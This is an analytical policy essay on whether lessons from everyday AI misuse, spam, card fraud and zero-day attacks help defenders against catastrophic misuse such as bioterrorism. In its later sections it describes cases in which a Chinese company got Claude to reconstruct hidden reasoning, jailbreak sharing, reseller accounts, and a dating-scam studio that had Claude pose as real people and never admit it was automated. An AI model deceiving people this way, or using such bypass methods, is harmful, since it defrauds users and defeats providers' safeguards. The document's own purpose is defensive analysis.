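Political scientists use the term competitive adaptation for contests in which each side keeps changing its methods in response to the other. Michael Kenney's *From Pablo to Osama* (2007) applies the idea to Colombian drug traffickers, al-Qaeda and the government agencies that pursued them. Traffickers often adapted faster because a small network could change its methods without waiting for approval, while agencies had to work through laws, budgets and layers of management. But governments had far more money and force, and they broke up the Medellín and Cali cartels. Smaller, less conspicuous groups then took over much of the trade.

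Resellers of AI access resemble the traffickers in that they work in small groups, make many attempts and can continue when some fail. Someone planning a biological attack, however, gets few attempts, and an arrest ends his learning. Aum Shinrikyo did learn from its failures, but slowly.

However, a would-be bioterrorist can use what petty attackers have learned. Scammers may already have found a reliable reseller, a jailbreak that works and a way to pass an identity check. Attackers' lessons can transfer, just as defenders' can, and the reseller whose customers include life scientists suggests that some already do.

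### How much transfer defenders need

A simple model with invented numbers can show how much transfer defenders need to keep up with attackers:

next year's risk ÷ this year's risk ≈ (1 − s × t)(1 + a)(1 + g)

In this model, s is the share of successful minor misuse that a year's improvements in defenses prevent, and t is how well those improvements carry over to catastrophic misuse. The variable a is attackers' yearly improvement, and g is the yearly growth in attempts by people capable of causing a catastrophe.

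Suppose defenders improve by 50% a year and attackers by 20%. If the number of capable attempts stays the same, catastrophic risk holds steady when one third of the defenders' improvement against minor misuse transfers to catastrophic misuse, because (1 − 0.5 × ⅓) × 1.2 = 1. If capable attempts grow by 25% a year, two thirds of the improvement has to transfer.

| Transfer | Yearly change in risk, attempts constant | Yearly change in risk, attempts growing 25% |
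|---|---|---|
| 0% | +20% | +50% |
| 10% | +14% | +42.5% |
| 33.3% | 0% | +25% |
| 66.7% | −20% | 0% |
| 90% | −34% | −17.5% |

Growth in attempts can raise the risk of catastrophic misuse even if every defensive improvement against minor misuse carries over. In that case, if attackers improve by 20% and capable attempts grow by 75%, risk still rises by 5% a year. Attempts could grow that fast if a new downloadable model suddenly made many more people capable of a serious attack.

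Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to put real numbers in the model. Transfer is probably high for hacking, but attackers there also improve quickly. In biology, attackers have less chance to practise, but transfer from fraud is probably low, so defenders could fall behind even attackers who learn slowly.

The model also treats all attackers alike, which can make the outlook seem better than it is. Suppose half of the risk comes from people against whom transfer is two thirds, and half from people against whom it is zero. The average is one third, so if the number of attempts stays constant, the total risk doesn't change in the first year. But the risk from the first group falls by 20% a year while the risk from the second rises by 20%. After five years, the total is 41% higher, and nearly all of it comes from the second group, which the improvements don't affect.

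Each block also gives attackers information, so treating the two sides as learning independently is another simplification. Suppose stricter enforcement raises defenders' yearly improvement from 25% to 50% and attackers' from 10% to 30%. If transfer is one third and the number of attempts stays constant, risk would grow by about 8% a year instead of 1%. If transfer is two thirds, risk would fall by 13% a year instead of 8%, so the stricter enforcement would be worthwhile.

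The model does not consider the harm of blocking legitimate defenders or whether the starting risk is acceptable. A steady 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade. The model also omits defences that companies and governments build directly against catastrophic misuse. If those reduced the risk by a further 12% a year, they would roughly cancel the 14% yearly rise in the table's case of 10% transfer and constant attempts. Defenders could therefore keep up even if they learned little of use from scams, provided they also did the work the anticipation view recommends.

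## What spam, payment fraud and malware show about learning from frequent attacks

Nobody has measured how much of what AI providers learn from minor misuse helps them prevent catastrophic misuse. Defenders have fought spam, payment fraud and malware for much longer, and the records are better. All three involve many careless attackers and a few skilled ones, so the records help show whether defences developed against everyday attacks also stopped the skilled attackers.

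### Spam filters

Email providers get labelled cases, which are examples with the right answer attached, almost for free, because users mark unwanted email as junk. The programmer Paul Graham, in *A Plan for Spam*, described a filter that turns these reports into a score. It counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate email. In one of Graham's examples, "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam emails and 3 of 500 legitimate ones, so the word's spam probability is

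(200/1,000) / (200/1,000 + 3/500) ≈ 0.971

When a new email arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them. If an email had only two such words, the formula would be

P(spam) = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Suppose the two words are "cash" and "free". Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* gives "free" a probability of 0.655 when it appears in the body of an email. The score is then 0.985, above Graham's cutoff of 0.9, so the filter blocks the email.

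Filters of this kind worked well on the spam of their day. Graham reported that they caught over 99% of it with almost no false alarms. Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* describes one user's filter that, with training, reached 95% accuracy within a day, 97% within a week and nearly 99% after two months.

In *Plan for Spam FAQ*, Graham doubted that spammers could beat the filter by padding their emails with random words, because a neutral word like "onion" would not be among the fifteen words the filter uses to score an email. But a word that occurs mostly in legitimate email would be among them. If the spammer adds one with a spam probability of 0.05, the score in the example drops to 0.77 and the email gets through.

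*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) tested what happens when a spammer knows which words to add to get past a filter. The test used 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list, and a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each spam email. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam emails before the spammer added words and all 481 afterwards.

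The researchers then built a filter that accounts for such tricks. When an email looks legitimate, the filter checks whether a spammer could easily have produced it by disguising a message that the ordinary filter would have blocked, and how likely that is. It missed only 93 of the padded emails and blocked no legitimate ones. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, it missed 164 emails, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter.

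Dalvi and colleagues derived the new filter from the spammer's aims and costs, not from a stock of padded emails, so its success supports the anticipation view at least as much as the learning view. The filter didn't end the contest. Over repeated rounds, the words that the spammer added came to count as signs of spam, so he stopped using them, and then they counted as signs of legitimate email again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels but stayed well above an ordinary filter's.

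These results assume that each side knows the other's methods and costs. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call this assumption unrealistic for the attacker, but they show that an attacker can reverse-engineer enough of a simple filter to plan attacks on it. Keeping up with attackers also costs money, because people have to label new examples. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) offers a partial remedy by using a group of classifiers that can detect when their performance may be slipping and retrain without human help.

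### The emails that filters miss

Spam filters have been much less effective against business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as someone such as an executive or supplier and asks an employee to send money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints about it, and CyberScoop puts the losses at almost $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. The 2024 totals were lower, at 21,442 complaints and close to $2.8 billion, according to Nacha's *FBI's IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025). The true losses are probably higher, since many victims never report the crime.

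A fraudulent request to pay an invoice can use exactly the same words as a real supplier's, so counting words doesn't help detect it. It may also go to only one person, so no other user has reported it as junk. By the time the victim reports it, the money is often gone. Sørensen's hypothetical scientist is also hard to detect because his questions look like everyone else's.

Business email fraud is a bigger problem for the learning view than a rare attack would be, because defenders get tens of thousands of labelled cases a year and still lose billions. More cases are not enough when the harmful message looks like an honest one. A rule that employees must phone a supplier before changing its bank details would probably prevent more fraud than a better filter. Companies can learn to adopt such a rule from small losses, as Bernardi and colleagues' adaptation cycle suggests, but the lesson applies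 to payments and would not protect anyone from a biological weapon.

### How banks score a payment

A bank can score a card payment much as Graham's filter scores an email, by combining clues that are more common in fraud than in honest payments. As a starting point, about 68 in every 100,000 remote card payments (mostly online purchases) were fraudulent in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*.

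Suppose 30% of fraudulent payments, but only 0.5% of honest ones, come from a device that the customer has never used before. A new device is then 60 times as common in fraud, so it raises the chance that a payment is fraudulent from 0.068% to about 3.9%. If the bank refused all such payments, it would turn away about 25 honest customers for every fraud it stopped, so it does better to ask for further proof of identity, such as a code from the customer's phone. If the bank approves a fraudulent payment anyway, the cardholder will usually spot it on a statement and dispute it, which gives the bank another labelled case.

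European law requires this further proof, which it calls strong customer authentication, unless an exemption applies. A bank may skip it for a payment it judges low-risk, but must then cover the loss if the payment was unauthorised. This gives the bank a direct reason to score the risk of payments accurately.

### Chip cards and the fraud that moved

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code each time, so a copy of an old code is useless at a shop terminal. The EBA and ECB credit the worldwide chip standard with helping to limit counterfeiting. In 2024, counterfeit cards accounted for 11% of the value of card fraud at shops and other physical terminals. Fraud at those terminals was only 17% of all card fraud, so counterfeits used there made up about 2% of the total.

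Chips held back skilled counterfeiters as well as clumsy ones. Unlike a filter, a chip works without recognising the attacker, just as trusted access works without recognising dangerous questions. Safeguards that make an attack harder for everyone seem more likely to also work against skilled attackers than safeguards that detect suspicious behaviour.

But a chip doesn't protect a customer who types the card number into a website. Remote payments made up 28% of the value of card payments in 2024 and 83% of the value of card fraud. Fraud took 0.091% of the money in remote card payments, 13 times the rate for payments in person. Some of this difference is probably due to displacement, in which criminals respond to a defence by attacking somewhere else. The figures begin in 2022, long after chips became common, so they don't show how much online fraud came from counterfeiters moving online and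 how much came from the growth of online shopping.

Strong customer authentication then made online payments safer, and fraud moved again. Card fraud rates were about 17 times higher than for domestic payments when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the law may not require strong authentication. Other criminals now trick customers into sending the money themselves. This manipulation accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Asking for a second proof of identity doesn't stop it, because the customer really is the one making the payment. The EBA (2025) concludes that strong authentication "remains effective against the fraud types it was designed to mitigate", but that manipulation needs new defences.

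Overall, banks have contained fraud without reducing it. Total losses rose by 17% in 2024 to €4.2 billion, while fraud's share of the value of all payments stayed at around 0.002%, as it had since 2022. That is a good result for a payment system, which can absorb such losses indefinitely.

Fraud also grew faster where customers bore more of the cost. Customers bore 38% of the losses from card fraud, which rose 4% in 2024, and about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers, which rose 24%. This fits the idea that banks work harder to prevent losses they have to cover. However, one year's growth is weak evidence, and payments customers authorised are harder to stop, whoever bears the loss.

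### Malware that nobody had seen before

Early antivirus programs relied on signatures, patterns that identify a known malicious file. An attacker can evade a signature by changing the file, so AI agents that keep rebuilding malware are a serious problem for this method. Later products added behavioural detection, which looks for suspicious actions, such as a program encrypting every document on a computer. Antivirus companies have plenty of everyday attacks to learn from. In records that the security company Symantec shared with researchers, its products detected known threats 225 million times on 9 million computers between December 2009 and August 2011.

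A zero-day attack exploits a flaw before the public knows about it, so users have no fix to install and antivirus companies have no signature for it. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș published a study in 2012 of how long such attacks went unnoticed. Its abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2012), in *Studying Zero-Day Attacks*, reprinted, describes them as too rare to turn up in laboratory experiments or on honeypots, the decoy computers that researchers set up to attract attackers. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, explain how they worked backwards from flaws that later became public:

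1. They listed publicly known flaws and the malware that exploited them.
2. They used the antivirus records to identify the exact files involved.
3. They looked for those files in the download histories of 11 million real computers, which covered about 300 million different files.
4. If a computer had downloaded one of the files before the flaw became public, they counted a zero-day attack.

Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. They treat these durations as minimums, because some attacks may have begun before their records did.

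Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. The exceptions include the flaw exploited by the Conficker worm, which infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months without anyone detecting it, so zero-day attacks aren't always small or targeted.

Capture-recapture can estimate how many attacks the study missed. Symantec's analysts had reported 43 zero-day flaws for the same years. If seven of the study's 18 were also on their list, the estimated total is 43 × 18 / 7, or about 111, roughly twice the 54 different flaws that the analysts and the study found between them. This estimate is very rough because the two lists are not fully independent and the study could not detect attacks that left no program file behind.

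After disclosure, the volume of attacks on these flaws rose by up to 100,000 times. Skilled attackers used the flaws first, and ordinary attackers followed in large numbers once the flaws were public. The learning view requires the opposite order, so that defenders can learn from ordinary attacks before the skilled ones occur.

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, shows how a common flaw can matter in a rare attack. It used four zero-day flaws to target industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery. Bilge and Dumitras found that other malware had exploited one of them for more than two years before the flaw became public in July 2010. If somebody had noticed the other malware and Microsoft had fixed the flaw, Stuxnet would have lost one of its ways in. The learning view expects defence to work this way. But everyday tools didn't detect the earlier use of the flaw in all that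 time, and Stuxnet's makers might have found a replacement.

Everyday experience can also help defenders who haven't seen similar attacks. Bilge and Dumitras recommend reputation scoring, which rates a file partly by how common it is. A company can tell that a file is unusually rare only if it has records of what millions of ordinary users download. Many harmless files are rare too, so a low score justifies a closer look but doesn't prove an attack.

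### Hardening that reached skilled attackers

Judging only by counts of exploited zero-day flaws, decades of experience with everyday attacks have not enabled defenders to keep skilled attackers out. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-day flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These totals tend to grow as old attacks come to light. Google's report for 2024 had counted 75 for that year and 98 for 2023, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025).

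Some products have made real progress that the totals don't show. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the flaws in 2025, a record low. Google's analysts take this as a sign that efforts to harden browsers are working, though they add that attackers have also become better at hiding. In all the attacks they analysed that escaped a browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, the attackers had to go through the operating system or the device's hardware rather than exploit a general weakness in the sandbox.

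Several attacks on phones needed a chain of three or more flaws. Chains take work to maintain as well as to build. If each flaw independently has a 50% chance of going unfixed for a year, an attack that needs three flaws has only a one in eight chance of still working after a year, compared with one in two for an attack that needs a single flaw. This mainly affects skilled attackers, since careless ones rarely use zero-day flaws.

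Spies and criminals also sometimes exploit the same flaw. In July 2025, a criminal group exploited a zero-day flaw that other attackers were using around the same time. Google suspects that one of those other attackers was a Russian group that engages in both crime and espionage. Fixing the flaw protected users from all of these attackers.

The learning view explains part of this, since worms and ordinary crime gave software makers strong reasons to improve their products. But the companies also paid for flaws that nobody had yet exploited, which fits the anticipation view. Bilge and Dumitras mention prizes of up to $60,000 for attacks on difficult targets such as Google's Chrome browser.

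As with card fraud, some attackers moved elsewhere. Just over half of the zero-day flaws that Google attributed to state-sponsored espionage groups in 2025 were in security products and edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls that connect an organisation to the internet. Most edge devices cannot run the detection software that protects laptops, so Google's count of 14 exploited flaws in them is probably too low. Many of these devices had basic weaknesses that better design would have prevented.

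Google could publish how many flaws each successful attack needed, with separate figures for spies, surveillance companies and criminals. This would show more clearly whether hardening hinders skilled attackers. If the number rose for spies year after year on phones and browsers, everyday hardening would be making their attacks more difficult. If it stayed flat because spies had switched to edge devices, hardening would mostly have redirected their attacks.

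### Four conditions for learning from attacks

Defenders learned best when they had many labelled cases and quick feedback, when each mistake did little harm, and when they bore the losses themselves. Catastrophic AI misuse does not meet these conditions well, especially in biology.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed | Catastrophic AI misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many labelled cases | Junk reports, and roughly 17 million fraudulent card payments in 2024 | Zero-day attacks, with 18 flaws found over four years | Very few in biology. Many in hacking, but hardly any close to a catastrophe |
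| Quick feedback | Users mark junk when they see it, and cardholders dispute payments after reading a statement | Zero-day attacks, which went on for 312 days on average | A provider may learn nothing until an attack, perhaps long after the user's last request |
| Small loss per error | One unwanted email, or about €76 for a fraudulent card payment | Business email fraud, at about $123,000 per complaint | Mass deaths or comparable damage |
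| A defender who bears the loss | Card payments, where customers bear 38% of fraud losses | Credit transfers, where customers bear about 85% | Most of the loss would fall on the public |

Business email fraud shows that these conditions are not sufficient. Defenders also need an affordable way to tell attacks from honest activity. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spam filter can examine every word of an email at almost no cost, while gathering information in counter-terrorism can take large staffs and expensive equipment and intrude on millions of people. An AI provider is somewhere in between. It can read a virologist's questions at little cost, but it would have to spend much more to find out what his laboratory is doing.

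A good classifier should also take into account how bad each kind of mistake is. Dalvi and colleagues assume that blocking a legitimate email is between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as missing a spam email. Under their lowest figure, a filter should block only emails that are at least 85% likely to be spam, and under their highest, only those that are at least 99.8% likely. For a provider that wants to prevent a catastrophe, missing a real plot is the worse mistake. If it were a million times as bad as refusing a harmless user, the provider should refuse any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of serving a plot. In the earlier example of 30,000 virologists, three of whom mean harm, the provider would have to refuse every virologist unless it could tell them apart in some other way.

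Hacking comes closer to meeting the conditions, because a large attack can include steps that criminals take every day. The last steps, such as taking control of a power station's machinery, are much rarer, and a defender may have no examples to learn from.

Simulated attacks can provide labelled cases and quick feedback, and can let defenders make mistakes that do little harm. But a spam filter's users also report messages with tricks its designers never imagined, and a red team for biological weapons has no similar source of unexpected attacks.

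## Whether lessons spread between companies

Defenders who learn quickly can still fail if companies don't share what they learn, because an attacker refused by one provider can try the next. Suppose five AI providers each have an 80% chance of stopping an attacker, and he tries them one after another. He has a 67% chance of getting help from at least one of them (1 − 0.8^5). If the first provider stops him and passes on enough information for each of the others to stop him 95% of the time, his overall chance falls to about 35%. If one of the other four never gets the warning, his chance is about 45%, and if one of the five has no safeguards, he is certain to get help.

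### What companies can pass on

The table gives rough estimates of how long different kinds of information stay useful. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI misuse.

| What a company shares | Example from Anthropic's 2026 cases | How long it probably stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Domains and network addresses | The websites of a network of fake dating apps | Hours to months, because attackers can replace them cheaply |
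| Account patterns | A reseller's logins through the same proxy servers as a banned network | Weeks to months, because the attacker needs new suppliers, cards and identities |
| Jailbreaks | The few techniques that got Claude to reveal its reasoning, out of 12,000 | Until every provider with the same weakness has fixed it |
| Descriptions of methods | How Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, recovered reasoning that Claude had hidden | Possibly years, if other products have similar designs |

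The information that is easiest to use tends to become outdated first. A company can block a domain automatically, but the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 had AI agents register new domains and set up the servers behind them. Anthropic saw the dating apps' traffic pass through one proxy server in April 2026 and published the server's address in September. By then, somebody else could have been using that address.

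A description of a method stays useful longer but takes more work to apply. For example, Claude gives users a coded reference in place of its full reasoning. Moonshot saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. An engineer at another company who read this description would have to work out whether their company's product had the same weakness.

Some patterns persist after an attacker switches accounts, because the attacker's employer requires them. In a Chinese operation against religious groups, the operator had Claude fill in set templates that included each target's exploitable weaknesses. The operator would probably use the same templates with a replacement account. Information about a reseller can also help against several of its customers at once. Some of the false accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from two other Chinese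 AI developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Jailbreaks may be the most useful lessons for companies to share, since Peng and colleagues needed only one example of each strategy to train a much stronger classifier. They are also the most dangerous to leak, because attackers could use a collection of working jailbreaks against any company that had not yet fixed them.

### A dating scam that used several companies' models

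The dating app network Anthropic calls GTG-15001 shows why one company's records may not be enough. A studio in China built more than 20 apps and advertised the people on them as real, but about three in four profiles were personas run by Claude. The rest belonged to gig workers, who made live video calls and followed victims on social media to make the apps seem authentic. Victims in the United States used up a quota by messaging and matching with people, and bought coins to refill it.

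The studio gave each model a separate job. Claude ran the personas' conversations and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Its instructions were never to admit that it was automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. A small model from another developer suggested three replies at a time to the gig workers, rated the attractiveness of faces, and screened photos and voices. An image-editing model produced the profile pictures.

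Apple and Google, which review apps before offering them in their stores, saw other parts of the operation. The apps contained an interface that appeared only during review. The studio gave the code different names in each app to defeat the checks that link similar apps, and could hide a built-in browser that sent payments to outside processors. An image company would have seen ordinary portrait editing.

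Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and told the other AI companies how the studio had used their models. It gave Apple and Google the identities under which the studio published its apps and details of how the studio evaded review. It also publicly released domains, the proxy's address, the technical names of two apps and a list of brands.

This was a sensible way to divide the information, because the companies that could act on the most sensitive details received them privately. But Anthropic does not report how many apps the stores removed, what the other AI companies did, or whether the studio came back. It also knew some of the apps only by internal numbers, so nobody could look for those by name.

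### Direct exchange and the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic passed on the dating case through direct contact, which seems to be the usual way for AI companies to share individual investigations. When people developing weapons software also used other companies' platforms, Anthropic told those companies so that they could act too. Anthropic also receives tips, such as OpenAI's about the Kenyan propaganda campaign. Outsiders learn of these exchanges only when a company chooses to mention them, and nobody publishes a total.

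Cooperation between the largest laboratories may be growing. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). He gave no details of the framework.

The main formal channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three subjects that it covers:

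- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including information about the people behind them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking.

The agreement is meant only for risks to national security and public safety. An ordinary dating scam therefore seems to fall outside it, but a jailbreak or reseller network found in the same investigation might qualify.

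Evidence that members use the channel comes mainly from the Forum itself. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) said the details of how the channel was implemented and used were unclear. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members have since shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and have used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on dual-use prompts in biology and hacking. The Forum gives no figures for warnings sent, accounts banned or weaknesses fixed, so its claim that the exchange improved safety, though plausible, can't be checked.

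OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share ways to detect Chinese companies that copy their models, according to the business commentary *Frontier Model Forum*, which relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report. This sharing has little to do with scams or weapons, but if the report is right, the three rivals can exchange even sensitive detection methods when they all face the same commercial threat.

### Government channels

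The US government has planned a centre, the AI-ISAC, for sharing information about threats to AI security. It is named after information sharing and analysis centres, through which companies in the same industry warn one another about attacks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that President Trump's AI Action Plan assigned the project jointly to the White House's cyber director, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

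In February 2026, an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, called the planned AI information-sharing centre an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre does not seem to have opened since, so it has no members or results to assess.

A different body, Gold Eagle, started in July 2026. Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that AI companies, security firms, banks and utilities will use it to coordinate fixes for software flaws, though the White House would not name the participants. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says that Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws that AI has found, checks them, removes duplicates and sends the valid ones to software makers and system operators. This could help defenders fix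 flaws before attackers find them, but Gold Eagle is meant for software flaws, so a warning about a suspicious virologist would not belong there.

AI companies also deal with governments directly. Many have voluntary channels to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Forum's executive director told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). CISA (2025) published a playbook on how companies can voluntarily report AI security incidents and what the agency does with the information. Anthropic often mentions that it shared a case with the authorities, but rarely says what they did next.

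People disagree about whether the government should create a new institution. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, because he thinks building on trusted relationships is faster than starting afresh. The AI-ISAC's slow progress supports his point about speed. But he runs one of the existing channels, and it reaches only six companies.

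### What older schemes have achieved

Internet platforms have shared information about illegal images for much longer. They exchange hashes, short codes computed from a file, which let them recognise copies without sharing the file itself. These hashes cover child abuse images and, through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, terrorist propaganda. After a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook said it had added more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video to the shared terrorism database. If one recording needs hundreds of entries, hashes are unlikely to catch many scams or dangerous questions, which people can keep rewording.

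Lantern is a closer model for AI companies. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that fights online child abuse, runs the programme, whose members share signs of suspicious accounts, such as email addresses and usernames. When Lantern launched in 2023, the Tech Coalition reported that links shared by the file-hosting company Mega during a pilot had helped Meta find and remove more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts. Meta therefore acted on the warning, though the figure doesn't measure how many of the users came back. AI companies have published nothing comparable.

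FS-ISAC, the banks' information-sharing centre, has circulated warnings about attacks since 1999. Its benefits are hard to measure, because a bank that blocks an address on another bank's advice seldom learns what the attack would have cost. But it shows that competitors can keep exchanging warnings for decades when the same criminals attack all of them.

### Why companies hold back

A provider that shares a suspicious conversation may expose a customer who did nothing wrong. It can reduce this risk by sharing only an indicator or a description of the method, but then the recipient has less evidence. Some customers use services that keep no record of their conversations, as the covert biology platform did, so the provider has little to share.

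The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives US companies some legal protection for defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. The law is due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Trump's AI task force has discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

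Competition law is another worry. InfoCom reports lawyers' warnings that coordination between the large AI laboratories could count as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei wants the government to consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, while Lehane thinks companies don't need one. The warning seems most relevant to agreements to slow development. Telling a rival about a jailbreak doesn't restrict anyone's output, and the Forum says its procedures comply with competition law. But Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export control law, which suggests that the uncertainty is a burden.

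Companies may also fear that admitting a problem will be used against them. The Department of Homeland Security has revived a council for discussing threats to critical infrastructure, but without its predecessor's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Health-ISAC's security chief says executives relied on those protections to speak candidly. Mandatory reporting can add to this fear. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the Forum, advises against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. A company's lawyers might prefer not to send a rival a private warning if doing so could oblige the company to report to a regulator.

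Commercial secrecy can also limit sharing, because explaining how a company caught someone may reveal how its product works. The Forum promises to protect members' intellectual property, which may reassure them but also makes the results harder for outsiders to examine.

Sharing can spread mistakes as well as lessons. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026. If four other companies had automatically copied those bans, the same users could have faced up to 168,000 more wrongful bans. To avoid this, Lantern treats a shared signal as a lead that each company has to investigate under its own rules. This protects innocent users but takes time, and the attacker may have moved on before the investigation ends.

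Providers outside the channel are the hardest problem. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not members of the Forum, and its members are unlikely to want to share their defences with companies they accuse of copying their models. But those companies may hold information that nobody else has. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its customers to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 false accounts. Anthropic could ban the accounts, but only Moonshot could reliably link each request to a customer.

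The Forum plans to try sharing with leading AI companies that are not members. A group of more than 120 organisations has proposed a broader exchange called SAFE, which would cover open and proprietary systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes plans for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, followed by joint analysis and reusable tests. The proposal was still a draft in August 2026, and it focuses more on AI security failures, especially those of AI agents, than on people who misuse chatbots. It could help companies that build on downloadable models, but it can't force people who run those models at home to install fixes.

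### Whether a biological warning would get through

The Forum's agreement explicitly covers biological weapons, so on paper its channel is better suited to a biological warning than to a warning about a scam domain. This weakens one argument for the learning view, because if companies share scam warnings through direct contact and public reports, handling those warnings doesn't give staff practice using the Forum's channel, unless the same staff handle both kinds of warning.

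In May 2026, Anthropic shared what it knew about the covert biology platform directly with the affected AI companies and with governments. The platform soon resumed work, and Anthropic doesn't say how the other companies responded. The case shows that one company can warn others about a biological risk, but not that the warning changes what they do.

The Forum's members could test this with a drill. A red team would divide a mock biological project and a mock scam among the same group of providers. The companies would record how long each warning took to reach someone with the authority to act, and whether that person understood it. If the biological warning did not get through at companies that handled the scam well, practice with scams would not be enough.

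A harder problem is that a biological warning may be most useful before any company is sure of it. In the earlier example, three of 30,000 virologists mean harm. If a dangerous virologist is 20 times as likely as an innocent one to set off a provider's alarm, the chance that a user means harm is only about 0.2% after one alarm, but about 44% after independent alarms at three providers. The three alarms together raise the odds from roughly 1:10,000 to 8,000:10,000. The true figure would be lower because the alarms would not be fully independent: an unusual but innocent project could set off all three.

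To combine such alarms, companies would have to share suspicions that are almost always wrong, and identify the scientists involved well enough to match their accounts across companies. Blocking a scam domain, by contrast, doesn't require knowing who owns it. In the published cases, companies have mostly shared findings after an investigation. Trusted access could make the matching easier, because providers would already have checked who their biology users are, but those users would need to know that one company could share its suspicions about them with the others.

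## Whether prosecuting AI-enabled fraud and abuse prepares police for worse

An AI company can close a suspicious virologist's account and warn its rivals about him, but only the authorities can search his laboratory or arrest him. Police and prosecutors get most of their practice with AI-enabled crime from fraud, sexual images and threats. That practice could give them skill with evidence from AI systems, legal precedents, contacts at AI companies and working relations with police abroad, and the prosecutions might deter other offenders. Some of these benefits would be as useful against a plot to kill thousands as against a scam, but others would hardly help.

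### How much AI-enabled crime ends in court

The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, according to PPC Land, with an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the $20,700 average for all online crime reported to the bureau. This doesn't show that AI doubles the damage, because people who lose more money may look harder at how the fraudster deceived them. iTnews reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses. That $632 million was about 7% of all the investment-scam losses the FBI recorded. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists methods that include cloned voices, forged identity documents, and videos that impersonate public figures or the victim's relatives.

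Comparing prosecutions with these complaints would not show how likely police are to catch an offender. One fraudster can cause hundreds of complaints, many victims never complain, and a case that police open this year may reach court years later.

Operations that start from a list of suspects allow a rough comparison of arrests with suspects. In February 2025, Danish police led Operation Cumberland against a group that distributed AI-generated images of child abuse. According to Good Morning America's *EU launches global sting operation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, police identified 273 suspects, searched 33 houses and arrested 25 people. They arrested about 9% of the suspects, though they may have arrested more since. Riehle (2025), in *Hit against AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, adds that such cases are especially hard because national laws on these images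 are lacking.

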